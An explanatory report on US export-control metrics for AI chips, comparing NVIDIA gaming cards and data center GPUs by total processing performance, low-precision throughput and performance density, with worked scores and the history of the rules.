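# Performance metrics that separate consumer graphics cards from controlled AI chips

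## Graphics cards, AI chips and the purpose of a dividing line

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that calculates the pictures on a computer screen. The American company NVIDIA sells GPUs to individuals on consumer graphics cards, mainly for games, under the name GeForce RTX. It also sells data center GPUs, which companies use in servers to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the more powerful data center chips, at first to China and later to other countries too, while trying to leave most gaming hardware unrestricted. This requires a rule that separates the two kinds of GPU, which is hard to write because both do the same arithmetic and some share the same chip design.

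### Why a gaming card can do AI work

A game represents its world as a mesh of triangles. For every frame, the GPU multiplies the coordinates of each triangle's corners by a small grid of numbers (a matrix) to find where they land on the screen, then calculates a color for every pixel. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, and the RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2022, fills it more than 100 times a second in many games. In its white paper on the card's design, NVIDIA counts over 600 light-ray calculations per pixel in one demanding mode of *Cyberpunk 2077*. Most pixels can be calculated independently of their neighbors, so the card has 16,384 small general-purpose arithmetic units, called shaders or, in NVIDIA's terms, CUDA cores, that work in parallel.

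Neural networks suit this machinery. A network consists of layers, and each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights, the numbers that the network has learned. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core of AI work reduces to multiplying matrices and vectors, which a massively parallel chip does more efficiently than an ordinary processor. In 2017 NVIDIA began to place matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, next to the shaders. A shader does one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock, while the first matrix unit did 64 of each, enough to multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third.

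A regulator can't define an AI chip as any chip with matrix units, because games use them too and a gaming card would be worse without them. NVIDIA's white paper on its newer Blackwell gaming cards describes DLSS, a technique in which a neural network generates the large majority of the pixels and the card draws only the rest in the traditional way.

NVIDIA's gaming and data center chips share a basic building block, which is repeated many times on each chip. The RTX 5090, the top Blackwell gaming card, has 170 of these blocks, each with 128 shaders and four matrix units. According to NVIDIA, each block in Blackwell Ultra, a data center chip, also has 128 shaders and four matrix units. NVIDIA (2025) describes the gaming version on its slides as "Same architecture, optimized for neural rendering".

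According to NVIDIA (2022), only two of the 66 pairs of blocks in the H100, a data center chip from 2022, can run the programs that draw graphics, so it makes a poor gaming chip. Regulators are troubled because a gaming card does make a usable AI chip.

Chips also differ in their number formats, dies, memory and links, and each difference affects where a dividing line could go.

A computer can store a number in 32 bits or, less precisely, in 16, 8 or 4 (written FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4). Neural networks work well with less precise numbers. Each halving of the length halves the storage and usually doubles the speed of a matrix unit. For ordinary, or dense, matrices, the RTX 5090 reaches 419 trillion operations per second in FP16, 838 trillion in FP8 and 1,676 trillion in FP4. The sparse rate is twice the dense rate, but it applies only if at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero.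 NVIDIA's product page for the card, *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises the sparse FP4 rate of 3,352 trillion operations per second. The card's shaders reach 105 trillion in FP32. A limit on "operations per second" therefore means very little unless it specifies the number format.

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. A larger die has room for more circuits, and the largest GPUs have dies close to the maximum size that chipmaking machines can print. The chip's main memory sits outside the die. Its capacity is how much data it holds, and its bandwidth is how fast data moves between it and the chip. Consumer cards use GDDR, a relatively cheap kind of memory. Large AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and has a much wider connection.

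Links, or interconnect, carry data from one chip to another. Every card here uses PCIe, the standard link in ordinary computers, which moves 64 gigabytes per second in its fourth generation and 128 in its fifth, counting both directions. NVIDIA's own NVLink moves 900 gigabytes per second on an H100.

### Training a model and running one

Training is the search for good weights. The network makes a prediction from a piece of text or an image. The software then measures the error, works out how to change each weight slightly to reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next example. Running a finished model, called inference, involves only the prediction and leaves the weights unchanged.

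GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows the scale of the first task, and by present standards it is small. It has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of words). A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

One H100 has a dense FP16 rate of about 990 trillion operations per second and would take roughly ten years to finish. An RTX 4090, at 165 trillion, would take sixty. A thousand H100s would finish in under four days. These times assume peak rates, which real programs don't reach, so the actual times are longer.

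Developers use many chips partly to save time and partly because a large model doesn't fit on one. GPT-3's weights alone take up 350 gigabytes in FP16, and an H100 holds 80. Training needs several times more memory because the software stores other numbers for each weight. Developers therefore split the model and its data across many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Training clusters have fast links because a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data. According to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that predates GPT-5, cutting-edge training takes tens of thousands of data center chips.

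Links between chips matter less for running a model. Requests from different users are independent, so if the model fits on one chip, a second chip can serve other users without exchanging data with the first. Memory matters more, because the chip rereads the weights for each new token. The H200 has the same arithmetic rates as the H100 but more and faster memory, and NVIDIA reports that it runs Meta's Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast. That figure is preliminary, and the H200 handled 32 requests at a time in the test, against 8 for the H100, so some of the gain comes from the size of the memory rather than its speed.

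A chip can thus be poor at training AI models but good at running them. Whether a rule should cover it depends on which use the rule is meant to limit.

### Eight chips

The chips below are all from NVIDIA, which has over 80 percent of desktop and over 90 percent of data center GPU sales, according to figures cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues. The first three are consumer cards and the other five are data center chips. Rates are in trillions of operations per second, and link speeds are totals for both directions.

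| Chip | Peak dense rate (format) | Die area | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 838 (FP8) | 750 mm² | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 GB/s | 128 GB/s (PCIe 5) |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 (FP8) | 608.5 mm² | 24 GB GDDR6X | 1,008 GB/s | 64 GB/s (PCIe 4) |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 320.7 (FP8) | 294.5 mm² | 12 GB GDDR6X | 504 GB/s | 64 GB/s (PCIe 4) |
| L4 | 242 (FP8) | 294.5 mm² | 24 GB GDDR6 | 300 GB/s | 64 GB/s (PCIe 4) |
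| L40S | 733 (FP8) | 608.5 mm² | 48 GB GDDR6 | 864 GB/s | 64 GB/s (PCIe 4) |
| H20 | 296 (FP8) | 814 mm² | 96 GB HBM3 | 4,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s (NVLink) |
| H100 | 1,979 (FP8) | 814 mm² | 80 GB HBM3 | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s (NVLink) |
| H200 | 1,979 (FP8) | 814 mm² | 141 GB HBM3e | 4,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s (NVLink) |

Most of these numbers come from NVIDIA's white papers and product pages. For the H100 and H200, NVIDIA lists the sparse rate of 3,958, and the dense rate is half of that. Consumer cards have two FP8 rates. A matrix unit multiplies short numbers but adds up the products in a longer format, and if the sums stay in 32 bits, the RTX 4090's rate drops from 660.6 to 330.3. An older NVIDIA white paper gave 660.6 for both cases. The table uses the faster rate, which overstates consumer cards' speed for most training, because training usually keeps its sums in 32 bits.

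The L40S rate is calculated by scaling the RTX 4090's rate from 128 building blocks to 142 at the same clock speed. *NVIDIA L40S Full Specs*, a third-party listing, gives the block count and clock speed. The PCIe entries for the L4 and L40S assume that they use the same PCIe generation as the gaming cards with the same dies.

The H20 row is the least certain. NVIDIA made this chip for the Chinese market and seems not to have published a datasheet on its site. A would-be buyer, 12150073, asked for one on the company's developer forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, and was referred to the sales team. The rate, memory and link figures come from a trade press article, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. The die area is that of the H100, assuming that the H20 and H200, also Hopper chips, use the same die.

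In two of the table's pairs, the gaming card and the data center chip have the same die design. The RTX 4070 Ti and the L4 both use NVIDIA's AD104 die. The gaming card has 60 working blocks and draws up to 285 watts, while the L4 has 58 and draws 72. The gaming card is therefore about a third faster at arithmetic, and its memory bandwidth is two thirds higher. The L4 has twice the memory, with error correction, in a small card that fits almost any server and can run around the clock. NVIDIA recommends it for AI, video and cloud gaming, where a server renders the game and streams the picture to the player.

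The RTX 4090 and the L40S share a larger die, AD102. A complete AD102 has 144 blocks, and NVIDIA enables 128 of them in the gaming card and 142 in the data center chip. The L40S is 11 percent faster at arithmetic but has 14 percent less memory bandwidth, again with twice the memory. Any rule based only on the silicon will have trouble treating the members of either pair differently.

### Who wants a line, and how it can fail

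The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, issued its first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022 and revised them on October 17, 2023. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the controls aim to limit China's ability to use large-scale AI systems for weapons by withholding the chips needed to train the most advanced models. CSET's analysts think officials wanted a lower performance threshold in 2023 because buyers could compensate for weaker data center chips by using more of them. On its own, the lower threshold would also have covered discontinued data center chips and gaming cards, which were never the target. BIS therefore added criteria to keep those out, including lighter rules for chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

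Proposals to cap or prohibit advanced AI development also need a dividing line, because capping AI computing power requires deciding which hardware counts toward the cap. Export controls apply to sales across a border, whereas a cap could apply to anyone who owns the chips, so a careless definition would subject owners of gaming PCs to regulation.

A dividing line can produce false positives, which are cards it restricts even though the buyer wants them for games, and false negatives, which are chips useful for training that it leaves unrestricted. Among the eight chips, a cutoff based on arithmetic speed alone that is low enough to catch the H20, at 296, also catches all three gaming cards. A cutoff high enough to spare the RTX 5090, at 838, lets through the H20, L40S and L4. Moving the cutoff only trades one kind of error for the other, which is why other measures are considered.

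False positives and false negatives depend on the buyer as well as the chip. If a rule controls the RTX 4090, every card that would have gone to a gamer is a false positive, and if the rule exempts it, every card that ends up in a training cluster is a false negative. No measurement of the card can remove both errors. How much the false negatives matter is an empirical question, but IAPS gives some reasons to take them seriously. A high-end consumer card costs less than a tenth as much as a data center chip and offers about three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar, and Chinese workshops refit such cards with better memory for AI work, according to news reports. In the same report, IAPS expects that even a large stockpile of these cards would not be enough to keep up with the most advanced models.

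A good measure also has to work when chip designers know the thresholds and can legally build to them. The 2022 rule used link speed as well as performance as criteria, so NVIDIA designed chips for China with slower links, such as the A800 at 400 gigabytes per second. BIS came to believe that these could train models nearly as well, and dropped the link criterion in 2023. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had links of 900 gigabytes per second and faster memory than the H100, but only 15 percent of its arithmetic rate. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* describes a related product, the L20, which NVIDIA built with the RTX 4090's die and adjusted to fit a performance threshold in the new rule.

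A metric works only if staying under its limit forces a designer to give up much of a chip's training ability. Otherwise, the limit will mostly lead companies to sell similar chips under new names. IAPS doubts that anyone has yet proposed a robust enough technical definition, and it advises BIS to keep its distinction between data center and other chips for now while looking for a measurement that could replace it.

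## Total processing performance and low-precision throughput

BIS's main measure of a chip is total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines how many operations the chip does per second with the bit length of the numbers it works on. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips in the US list of controlled exports. Lower thresholds of 2,400 and 1,600 apply only to data center chips that also have enough performance per unit of die area.

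### How to calculate the score

The technical notes to 3A090, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote them, define the score this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of this step. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input counts as 16 bits. If a chip supports several formats, the exporter calculates the score for each and uses the highest.

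The factor of 2 comes from an industry convention. Datasheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The RTX 4090 can do 330.3 trillion multiply-accumulates per second in FP8, which NVIDIA lists as 660.6 trillion operations. Both figures lead to the same score:

2 × 330.3 × 8 ≈ 5,285

660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285

Some press accounts put the datasheet figure into the formula as if it were MacTOPS, which doubles it a second time. This gives the RTX 4090 a score of 10,570. That card is over the threshold either way, but the same mistake raises the RTX 4070 Ti from 2,566 to 5,131, which wrongly puts it over the threshold too.

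Using the sparse rate causes a similar error. The notes require the dense rate, but NVIDIA advertises the RTX 4090 with its sparse rate of 1,321 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second). The dense rate is a better guide to training speed because training mostly uses dense matrices, partly because the weights keep changing and don't keep a fixed pattern of zeros unless the developer imposes one. Calculating TPP from 1,321 and also doubling the result gives the RTX 4090 a score of about 21,100, well above the H200's true score.

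These are the correct scores for the eight chips:

| Chip | TPP | 4,800 or more? |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | Yes |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 2,566 | No |
| L4 | 1,936 | No |
| L40S | 5,864 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | Yes |

All eight chips reach their highest TPP in FP8, though some reach the same TPP in other formats. TPP therefore ranks them in the same order as their FP8 rates, and it is no better than a plain FP8 limit at distinguishing gaming cards from data center chips. Unlike an FP8 limit, TPP can also compare chips that don't share a format.

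TPP is calculated for the finished product, not the bare die. A die can have a higher TPP than the chip made from it because companies often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, according to CSET. The AD102 die in the RTX 4090 would have a TPP of about 5,945 if all 144 of its blocks worked. Putting several weaker chips on one circuit board doesn't help an exporter, because the board's total TPP counts.

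TPP is hard to check early in production because, according to CSET, chip factories have no technology for reading it from customers' design files and mostly rely on what customers tell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip. An approved designer can overcome the presumption by attesting to the chip's TPP and performance density. The factory or an approved packaging company can also overcome it by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The die in the RTX 4070 Ti has about 36 billion, so even an upper mid-range gaming chip can require the designer's attestation.

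### The measure it replaced

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) used "bits × TOPS", also with a threshold of 4,800. In its worked example, which BIS kept in 2023, a chip reaches the threshold with 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. The 2022 measure already used dense rates and the highest score over all formats. CSET calls the 2022 and 2023 measures "extremely similar" and sees the new definition mainly as extra detail to help companies comply.

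Companies needed more detail because the 2022 text was vague about what counts as an operation. Its list included integer and floating-point arithmetic, but also "bit-manipulation" and "bitwise" operations, which computers use for many purposes. One commenter asked whether the list covered any kind of data processing, and how to treat parts for routers and switches. BIS replied that it hadn't intended to cover telecommunications equipment. Another commenter complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation, and BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

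The 2022 notes also had a separate counting rule for circuits that don't execute ordinary machine instructions. Updating an output from N inputs counted as 2N − 1 operations. A multiply-accumulate with inputs A, B and C therefore counted as five operations, rather than the two a datasheet would list.

The 2022 definition of bit length, the highest of any input or output, caused a bigger problem. When a matrix unit multiplies 8-bit integers, it adds the products to a 32-bit total, so someone reading the text literally could count the whole step as 32 bits. The RTX 4090 would then score 660.6 × 32, or about 21,100, and even the L4 would reach 7,744. BIS can't have meant this, because its own example assigned 8 bits to 8-bit integer arithmetic. Under the 2023 text, only the inputs to the multiplication count, which removes the ambiguity. BIS had considered writing a guide to the old calculation,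 but decided to simplify the rule instead after consulting its technical advisory committee.

Some ambiguity may remain because the notes require exporters to add up the TPP of every processing unit on a chip, and a graphics card has both matrix units and shaders. The shaders of an RTX 4090 do about 83 trillion FP32 operations per second, which gives them a TPP of 2,643. Adding that to the matrix units' TPP would give 7,928. CSET's instructions don't mention such a sum and use the chip's highest value across the different formats. NVIDIA evidently reads the rule the same way, since its cards for China would be far over the threshold if the shaders counted as well.

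The threshold of 4,800 is just below the TPP of NVIDIA's A100, the company's main data center chip from 2020 until the H100. The A100 has dense rates of 312 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, and both give a TPP of 4,992, which is 4 percent above the threshold. In 2022, 3A090 covered a chip only if it also had links of at least 600 gigabytes per second, which is exactly the A100's rate. BIS seems to have chosen both thresholds to match the A100. The A800 had the same arithmetic rate, so only its slower links kept it outside the rule.

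Another entry in the control list, for less sensitive chips, covers any chip that reaches 8 TOPS, regardless of bit length. The slowest chip in the table exceeds that threshold thirty times over. Such a low threshold is tolerable only because the entry requires licenses for few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

BIS has since used TPP in other rules. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review some exports to China case by case instead of presuming denial. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a separate limit. The H200 meets both conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, 2026, that applies TPP to whole data centers, with a threshold of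 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

### The RTX 4090 and 4090D

NVIDIA began selling the RTX 4090 on October 12, 2022, five days after BIS issued its first chip rule. The gaming card's TPP of 5,285 was higher than that of the A100, the chip that the threshold apparently targeted. The card fell outside the rule only because its PCIe link was about a tenth as fast as the rule required for a chip to be controlled.

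The RTX 4090's TPP is 6 percent higher than the A100's, but the A100 is nearly twice as fast at the arithmetic that matters most for training. TPP counts a chip's best score, whether or not that kind of arithmetic suits training. The RTX 4090 reaches its score of 5,285 with 8-bit integers, which developers use mainly for running finished models, and in floating-point formats only when the matrix units add up their products in 16 bits. With the 32-bit sums usual in training, the card performs 165 trillion FP16 operations per second, while the A100 still performs 312 trillion.

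When BIS dropped the link criterion in October 2023, the RTX 4090 became a controlled product. The exemption for chips not meant for data centers didn't cover it, because that exemption only applies below a total processing performance of 4,800. The card was still less restricted than an H100. CSET explains that a seller could use a license exception, which for China meant notifying BIS at least 25 days before shipment and waiting for its answer. A sale to Vietnam needed no license, even if the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese company.

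In December 2023 NVIDIA introduced the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market. It has 114 working blocks instead of 128, at the same official clock speed, which reduces the FP8 rate in proportion:

660.6 × 114 / 128 ≈ 588.4

588.4 × 8 ≈ 4,707

The card is therefore 2 percent under the threshold. NVIDIA said it was about 5 percent slower than the RTX 4090 in 4K games with ray tracing and DLSS, the neural upscaling technique. The slowdown is less than half of the 11 percent cut in arithmetic throughput, partly because game speed also depends on memory, which NVIDIA left unchanged, and on the computer's main processor.

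Chinese buyers lost very little by getting the RTX 4090D instead of the RTX 4090, whether they wanted the card for gaming or AI. Nine RTX 4090Ds have as much arithmetic performance as eight RTX 4090s, and each still has 24 gigabytes of memory. The threshold mostly adds a small cost per unit of computing power, and would add a larger one only if it were much lower.

Owners can also run most graphics cards above their official clock speed, and NVIDIA confirmed that this was true of the RTX 4090D. An increase of 2 percent is enough to take that card past a TPP of 4,800. This doesn't change its legal status, because the notes define a chip's rate as the highest that the manufacturer claims in its documentation. A rule needs a convention like this because no two cards run at exactly the same speed, but it means that TPP describes a product's specification more than what a particular card can do.

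### What the bit length does to the score

NVIDIA advertised 3,352 AI TOPS for the RTX 5090, about two and a half times the 1,321 it advertised for the RTX 4090, but TPP rose only 27 percent, from 5,285 to 6,704. Most of the gap between the two increases comes from NVIDIA quoting the older card's speed in FP8 and the newer card's in FP4. If BIS had set a limit in unweighted operations per second, the limit would have become stricter every time chipmakers added a shorter format, even if chips got no faster in existing formats.

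Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation, so the score stays the same across precisions as long as halving the bit length doubles the speed. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits, which gives a score of 4,992 at each. The RTX 5090's scores in FP16, FP8 and FP4 also match each other.

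The doubling has a physical basis. The wiring that feeds a matrix unit can deliver a certain number of bits per tick of the clock, and the same number of bits can carry twice as many numbers if each is half as long. But the multiplication circuit itself shrinks by more than half, so a designer who also improves the wiring can go beyond a doubling. NVIDIA did so with Blackwell Ultra, its 2025 data center chip, which has a dense rate of about 5,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 15,000 trillion in FP4:

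5,000 × 8 = 40,000

15,000 × 4 = 60,000

Total processing performance (TPP) uses the higher value, so faster four-bit (FP4) arithmetic alone raises the chip's TPP by 50%. How well the higher score reflects the chip's training performance depends on how much of a training run can use FP4.

Developers have shown that FP8 works for training. In 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with most matrix multiplications in FP8, keeping more sensitive parts of the calculation in longer formats. FP4 is harder to use because four bits can represent only 16 values. Developers therefore store a scaling factor for each small group of numbers, which fits those values to the group's range. In 2025 NVIDIA researchers used this approach, with some layers in a longer format, to train a language model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. Its test results nearly matched those of a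 version trained in FP8.

Those exceptions take up a surprising amount of time. Suppose that 85 percent of the matrix work runs in FP4, at three times the FP8 speed, and the other 15 percent runs in 16 bits, at half the FP8 speed. Compared with doing everything in FP8, the work takes

0.85 / 3 + 0.15 × 2 ≈ 0.58

of the time. The chip is then 1.7 times as fast, not three times, before counting any delay from memory or links. On Blackwell Ultra this is still more than the 1.5 times by which FP4 raises its TPP. If FP4 were only twice as fast as FP8, as on the RTX 5090, the same mixture would give a speedup of about 1.4 while adding nothing to the score.

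Four-bit arithmetic can be more useful for training than its total processing performance (TPP) score implies. Suppose two chips each perform 300 trillion FP16 operations per second, giving both a TPP of exactly 4,800. The first has no shorter format suited to training, while the second also performs 600 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 1,200 trillion in FP4. Their TPP is still the same, but a developer who can train in FP8 will get up to twice as much work out of the second chip, and FP4 could increase the advantage further.

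TPP can also overstate a chip's usefulness for training. A chip with 1,200 trillion operations per second in FP4 and very little performance in higher-precision formats would score 4,800. It might be excellent at running finished models, which tolerate low precision better, but a poor choice for training. Because TPP doesn't distinguish between the two uses, a rule aimed at training would need a minimum precision or a separate limit for each format.

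Because TPP multiplies throughput by bit length, it can also overstate the usefulness of long formats for AI. The RTX 5090's shaders perform 105 trillion FP32 operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 3,350 without counting the matrix units. The H20 performs 148 trillion FP16 operations per second with its matrix units running at full speed, but its TPP is only 2,368. The H20's operations are more useful for AI than the shaders' because there are more of them and neural networks rarely need 32 bits for their multiplications.

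Adjusted peak performance, an older US measure for whole computers, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which matters in scientific simulations. At 64 bits, an H100 reaches 67 trillion operations per second and an RTX 4090 about 1.3 trillion, a wider gap than on any low-precision measure. But the L40S and H20 are about as slow as the RTX 4090 at 64 bits, and chipmakers can remove most of an AI chip's 64-bit capability without slowing training.

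### Limiting only the matrix units

NVIDIA took a different approach with the RTX 5090D, which it released in China in January 2025. It kept all 170 blocks, the shader count and the clock speeds of the RTX 5090, and reduced only the matrix rate. The advertised figure fell from 3,352 to 2,375 AI TOPS. Both are sparse FP4 rates, so converting them to TPP means halving them and multiplying by 4:

3,352 / 2 × 4 = 6,704

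2,375 / 2 × 4 = 4,750

The 5090D is 1 percent under the threshold. NVIDIA cut its matrix performance by 29 percent, which had almost no effect on games because the shaders do most of the drawing. If NVIDIA had instead disabled whole blocks, as it did with the 4090D, it would have had to disable nearly three in ten of them, and gaming performance would have fallen noticeably. NVIDIA later released a 5090D V2, which also has less memory.

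The RTX 5090D suggests a rule that limits matrix throughput but not shader throughput. Limiting shader throughput would not work, because gaming cards have more of it than most AI chips. The table lists each chip's 16-bit matrix rate with 32-bit accumulation, its FP32 shader rate, and the ratio of its FP8 matrix rate, taken from the earlier table, to its shader rate. Rates are dense and in trillions of operations per second. The H20's shader rate comes from press reports.

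| Chip | 16-bit matrix rate, 32-bit sums | Shader rate | FP8 matrix rate ÷ shader rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 105 | 8 |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 83 | 8 |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| L4 | 121 | 30 | 8 |
| L40S | 366 | 92 | 8 |
| H20 | 148 | 44 | 7 |
| H100 | 990 | 67 | 30 |
| H200 | 990 | 67 | 30 |

The H100 has nearly four times as much matrix throughput per unit of shader throughput as any gaming card, but this ratio, shown in the last column, doesn't separate every AI chip from gaming cards. The L4 and L40S use gaming dies, so their ratio is the same as a gaming card's. The H20's is even lower, because NVIDIA cut its matrix rate more deeply than its shader rate. A manufacturer could also easily meet a limit on the ratio by adding shaders to an AI chip, though the shaders would take up die area.

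The 16-bit rate separates the cards better than TPP does. A limit of 300 would cover the L40S, H100 and H200 and exclude all three consumer cards, although it would also miss the L4 and H20. No TPP threshold can separate the same cards, because the RTX 5090 has a higher TPP than the L40S. The 16-bit rate works better because NVIDIA runs the matrix units on consumer cards at half speed when they keep their sums in 32 bits, but runs them at full speed on data center cards with the same die. NVIDIA could stop doing this, and other companies might not do it at all. Software can also recover part of the lost speed by adding up short runs of products in 16 bits and then combining the results in 32 bits.

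Extending the same idea to shorter formats wouldn't work. The RTX 5090 runs FP4 at full speed even with 32-bit sums, so a rule that took the highest score over all formats would again give it a score of 6,704. The rule would have to list the formats it covers, and someone would have to revise the list as training methods changed.

The present TPP threshold leaves enough matrix throughput for current games, since the RTX 5090D has about the same TPP as the RTX 4090D, which runs DLSS well. A much lower limit could slow games. For example, if a frame takes 10 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond for the neural network, cutting the matrix rate by 29 percent lengthens the neural network step to 1.4 milliseconds and the whole frame by 4 percent. Cutting the matrix rate to a tenth would lengthen the step to 10 milliseconds and the frame to 19, nearly halving the frame rate.

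Games are also likely to need more matrix performance over time. DLSS began as a way to upscale images and now generates whole frames, and NVIDIA wants developers to use neural networks for materials and lighting. A limit that doesn't affect gamers today could become a handicap within a few years, although game developers might adapt if enough of their customers owned limited cards.

A limit that mattered for AI would have to be much stricter than the one the RTX 5090D meets. That card scores twice as high as the H20, a chip that NVIDIA sells for AI data centers. NVIDIA would have to cut the RTX 5090's matrix units by 65 percent to bring them down to the H20's score. The card's total TPP would still be higher than the H20's, because its shaders alone score about 3,350. The rule would therefore have to exclude shaders and define matrix units precisely enough that a company couldn't avoid the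 limit by calling them something else.

How long the limit lasts also depends on how the manufacturer imposes it. Permanently disabling circuits at the factory is the most durable way, since the buyer can't easily restore them. A limit in firmware, the software stored on the card, or in the driver, the program through which the computer controls the card, leaves the faster hardware in place and lasts only until someone changes or replaces that software. Firmware can be fairly secure if the card accepts only versions signed by the manufacturer. A driver is harder to secure because it runs on a computer that the owner controls. In either case, a method that removes the limit from one card could work on every card of the same model, and the manufacturer can't reliably update cards already sold. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have explained which method it used for the RTX 5090D.

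The notes to 3A090 are unclear about how to rate a card whose speed is limited by software. They require the maximum rate that is "theoretically possible" and then assume that this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims. The two may differ for such a card, because its circuits could theoretically run faster than any figure on the datasheet. BIS would have to decide which rate counts. If it chose the theoretical rate, a manufacturer could stay under the threshold only by changing the hardware.

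## Performance density

A limit on total processing performance (TPP) applies to one chip at a time, so a buyer can get around it by using several small chips in place of a large one. In October 2023 BIS added a second measure, performance density, to prevent this. It divides a chip's score by the area of its silicon:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimeters

If NVIDIA cut the H100's design into eight equal chips, each would have an area of about 102 mm² and a TPP of 1,979, well below a threshold of 4,800. Each chip's performance density would match the H100's 19.4, because TPP and area would both fall by a factor of eight. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it added the density measure because of the risk of such a substitution. Its press release announcing the rule, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, describes the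 density threshold as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

The protection stops at a TPP of 1,600 because the rule ignores density below that level. If NVIDIA cut the H100 into ten chips instead of eight, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and need no license under 3A090. The chips would have to arrive on separate circuit boards, because the rule adds up the TPP of all the chips on a board.

### Which silicon counts

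The applicable die area is the total area of a product's logic dies that are made with non-planar transistors. A logic die mainly calculates, unlike a memory chip. In a planar transistor, the gate, which switches the current on and off, lies flat on top of the channel that carries the current. In a FinFET, the most common non-planar type, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three sides of it. This gives the gate better control of the current and lets manufacturers make the transistor smaller. Intel introduced FinFETs in 2011 and now also makes non-planar transistors whose gate completely surrounds the channel (Intel, 2026).

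According to CSET, the definition typically covers manufacturing processes of 16 nanometers or below. All eight chips in the specification table qualify, so their whole die area counts. BIS official Thea Kendler said at a November 2023 briefing that the area includes caches, which are small, fast memories on the die, but excludes separate memory stacks such as HBM.

The density calculation probably includes only non-planar silicon because older, planar silicon is cheap. If all silicon counted, a designer could lower a chip's density by packaging it with a large, nearly useless die from an old production line. Many AI chips already sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that wires the processor to its memory and is usually made with an old process. Counting it would make these chips look less advanced than they are. The choice of which dies to count will matter more often, because products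 with several dies increasingly combine planar and non-planar transistors, as Synopsys' *From Gate All Around to Complementary FETs* notes.

Under this definition, a chip with only planar transistors has an applicable area of zero, so its performance density is undefined. Presumably only the TPP threshold of 4,800 can apply to it.

### The thresholds

3A090 uses TPP and performance density to define two categories. Data center chips in 3A090.a need a regular license, which BIS has usually denied for China. Data center chips in 3A090.b were eligible under the 2023 rule for the same license exception as the RTX 4090.

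| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

The last row has no upper limit on TPP, but in practice it ends at 4,800, where the first row starts to apply. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule doesn't include any change to these thresholds.

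The threshold of 5.92, like the TPP threshold of 4,800, seems to come from the A100, whose 826 mm² die gives it a density of 6.04, 2 percent above the threshold. Its 2017 predecessor, the V100, has a TPP of 2,000 on an 815 mm² die, for a density of about 2.5. That puts it outside every row of the table, although a TPP threshold of 1,600 alone would have covered it. CSET thinks officials wanted to leave discontinued chips like this one uncontrolled.

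### The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti

The L4 is the clearest case of a chip that BIS restricts only because of its density. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* uses it as a worked example:

1,936 / 294.5 ≈ 6.6

The L4's TPP is well under half of 4,800, yet its density puts it in 3A090.a, the same category as the H100. The RTX 4070 Ti, made from the same die design, comes out higher:

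2,566 / 294.5 ≈ 8.7

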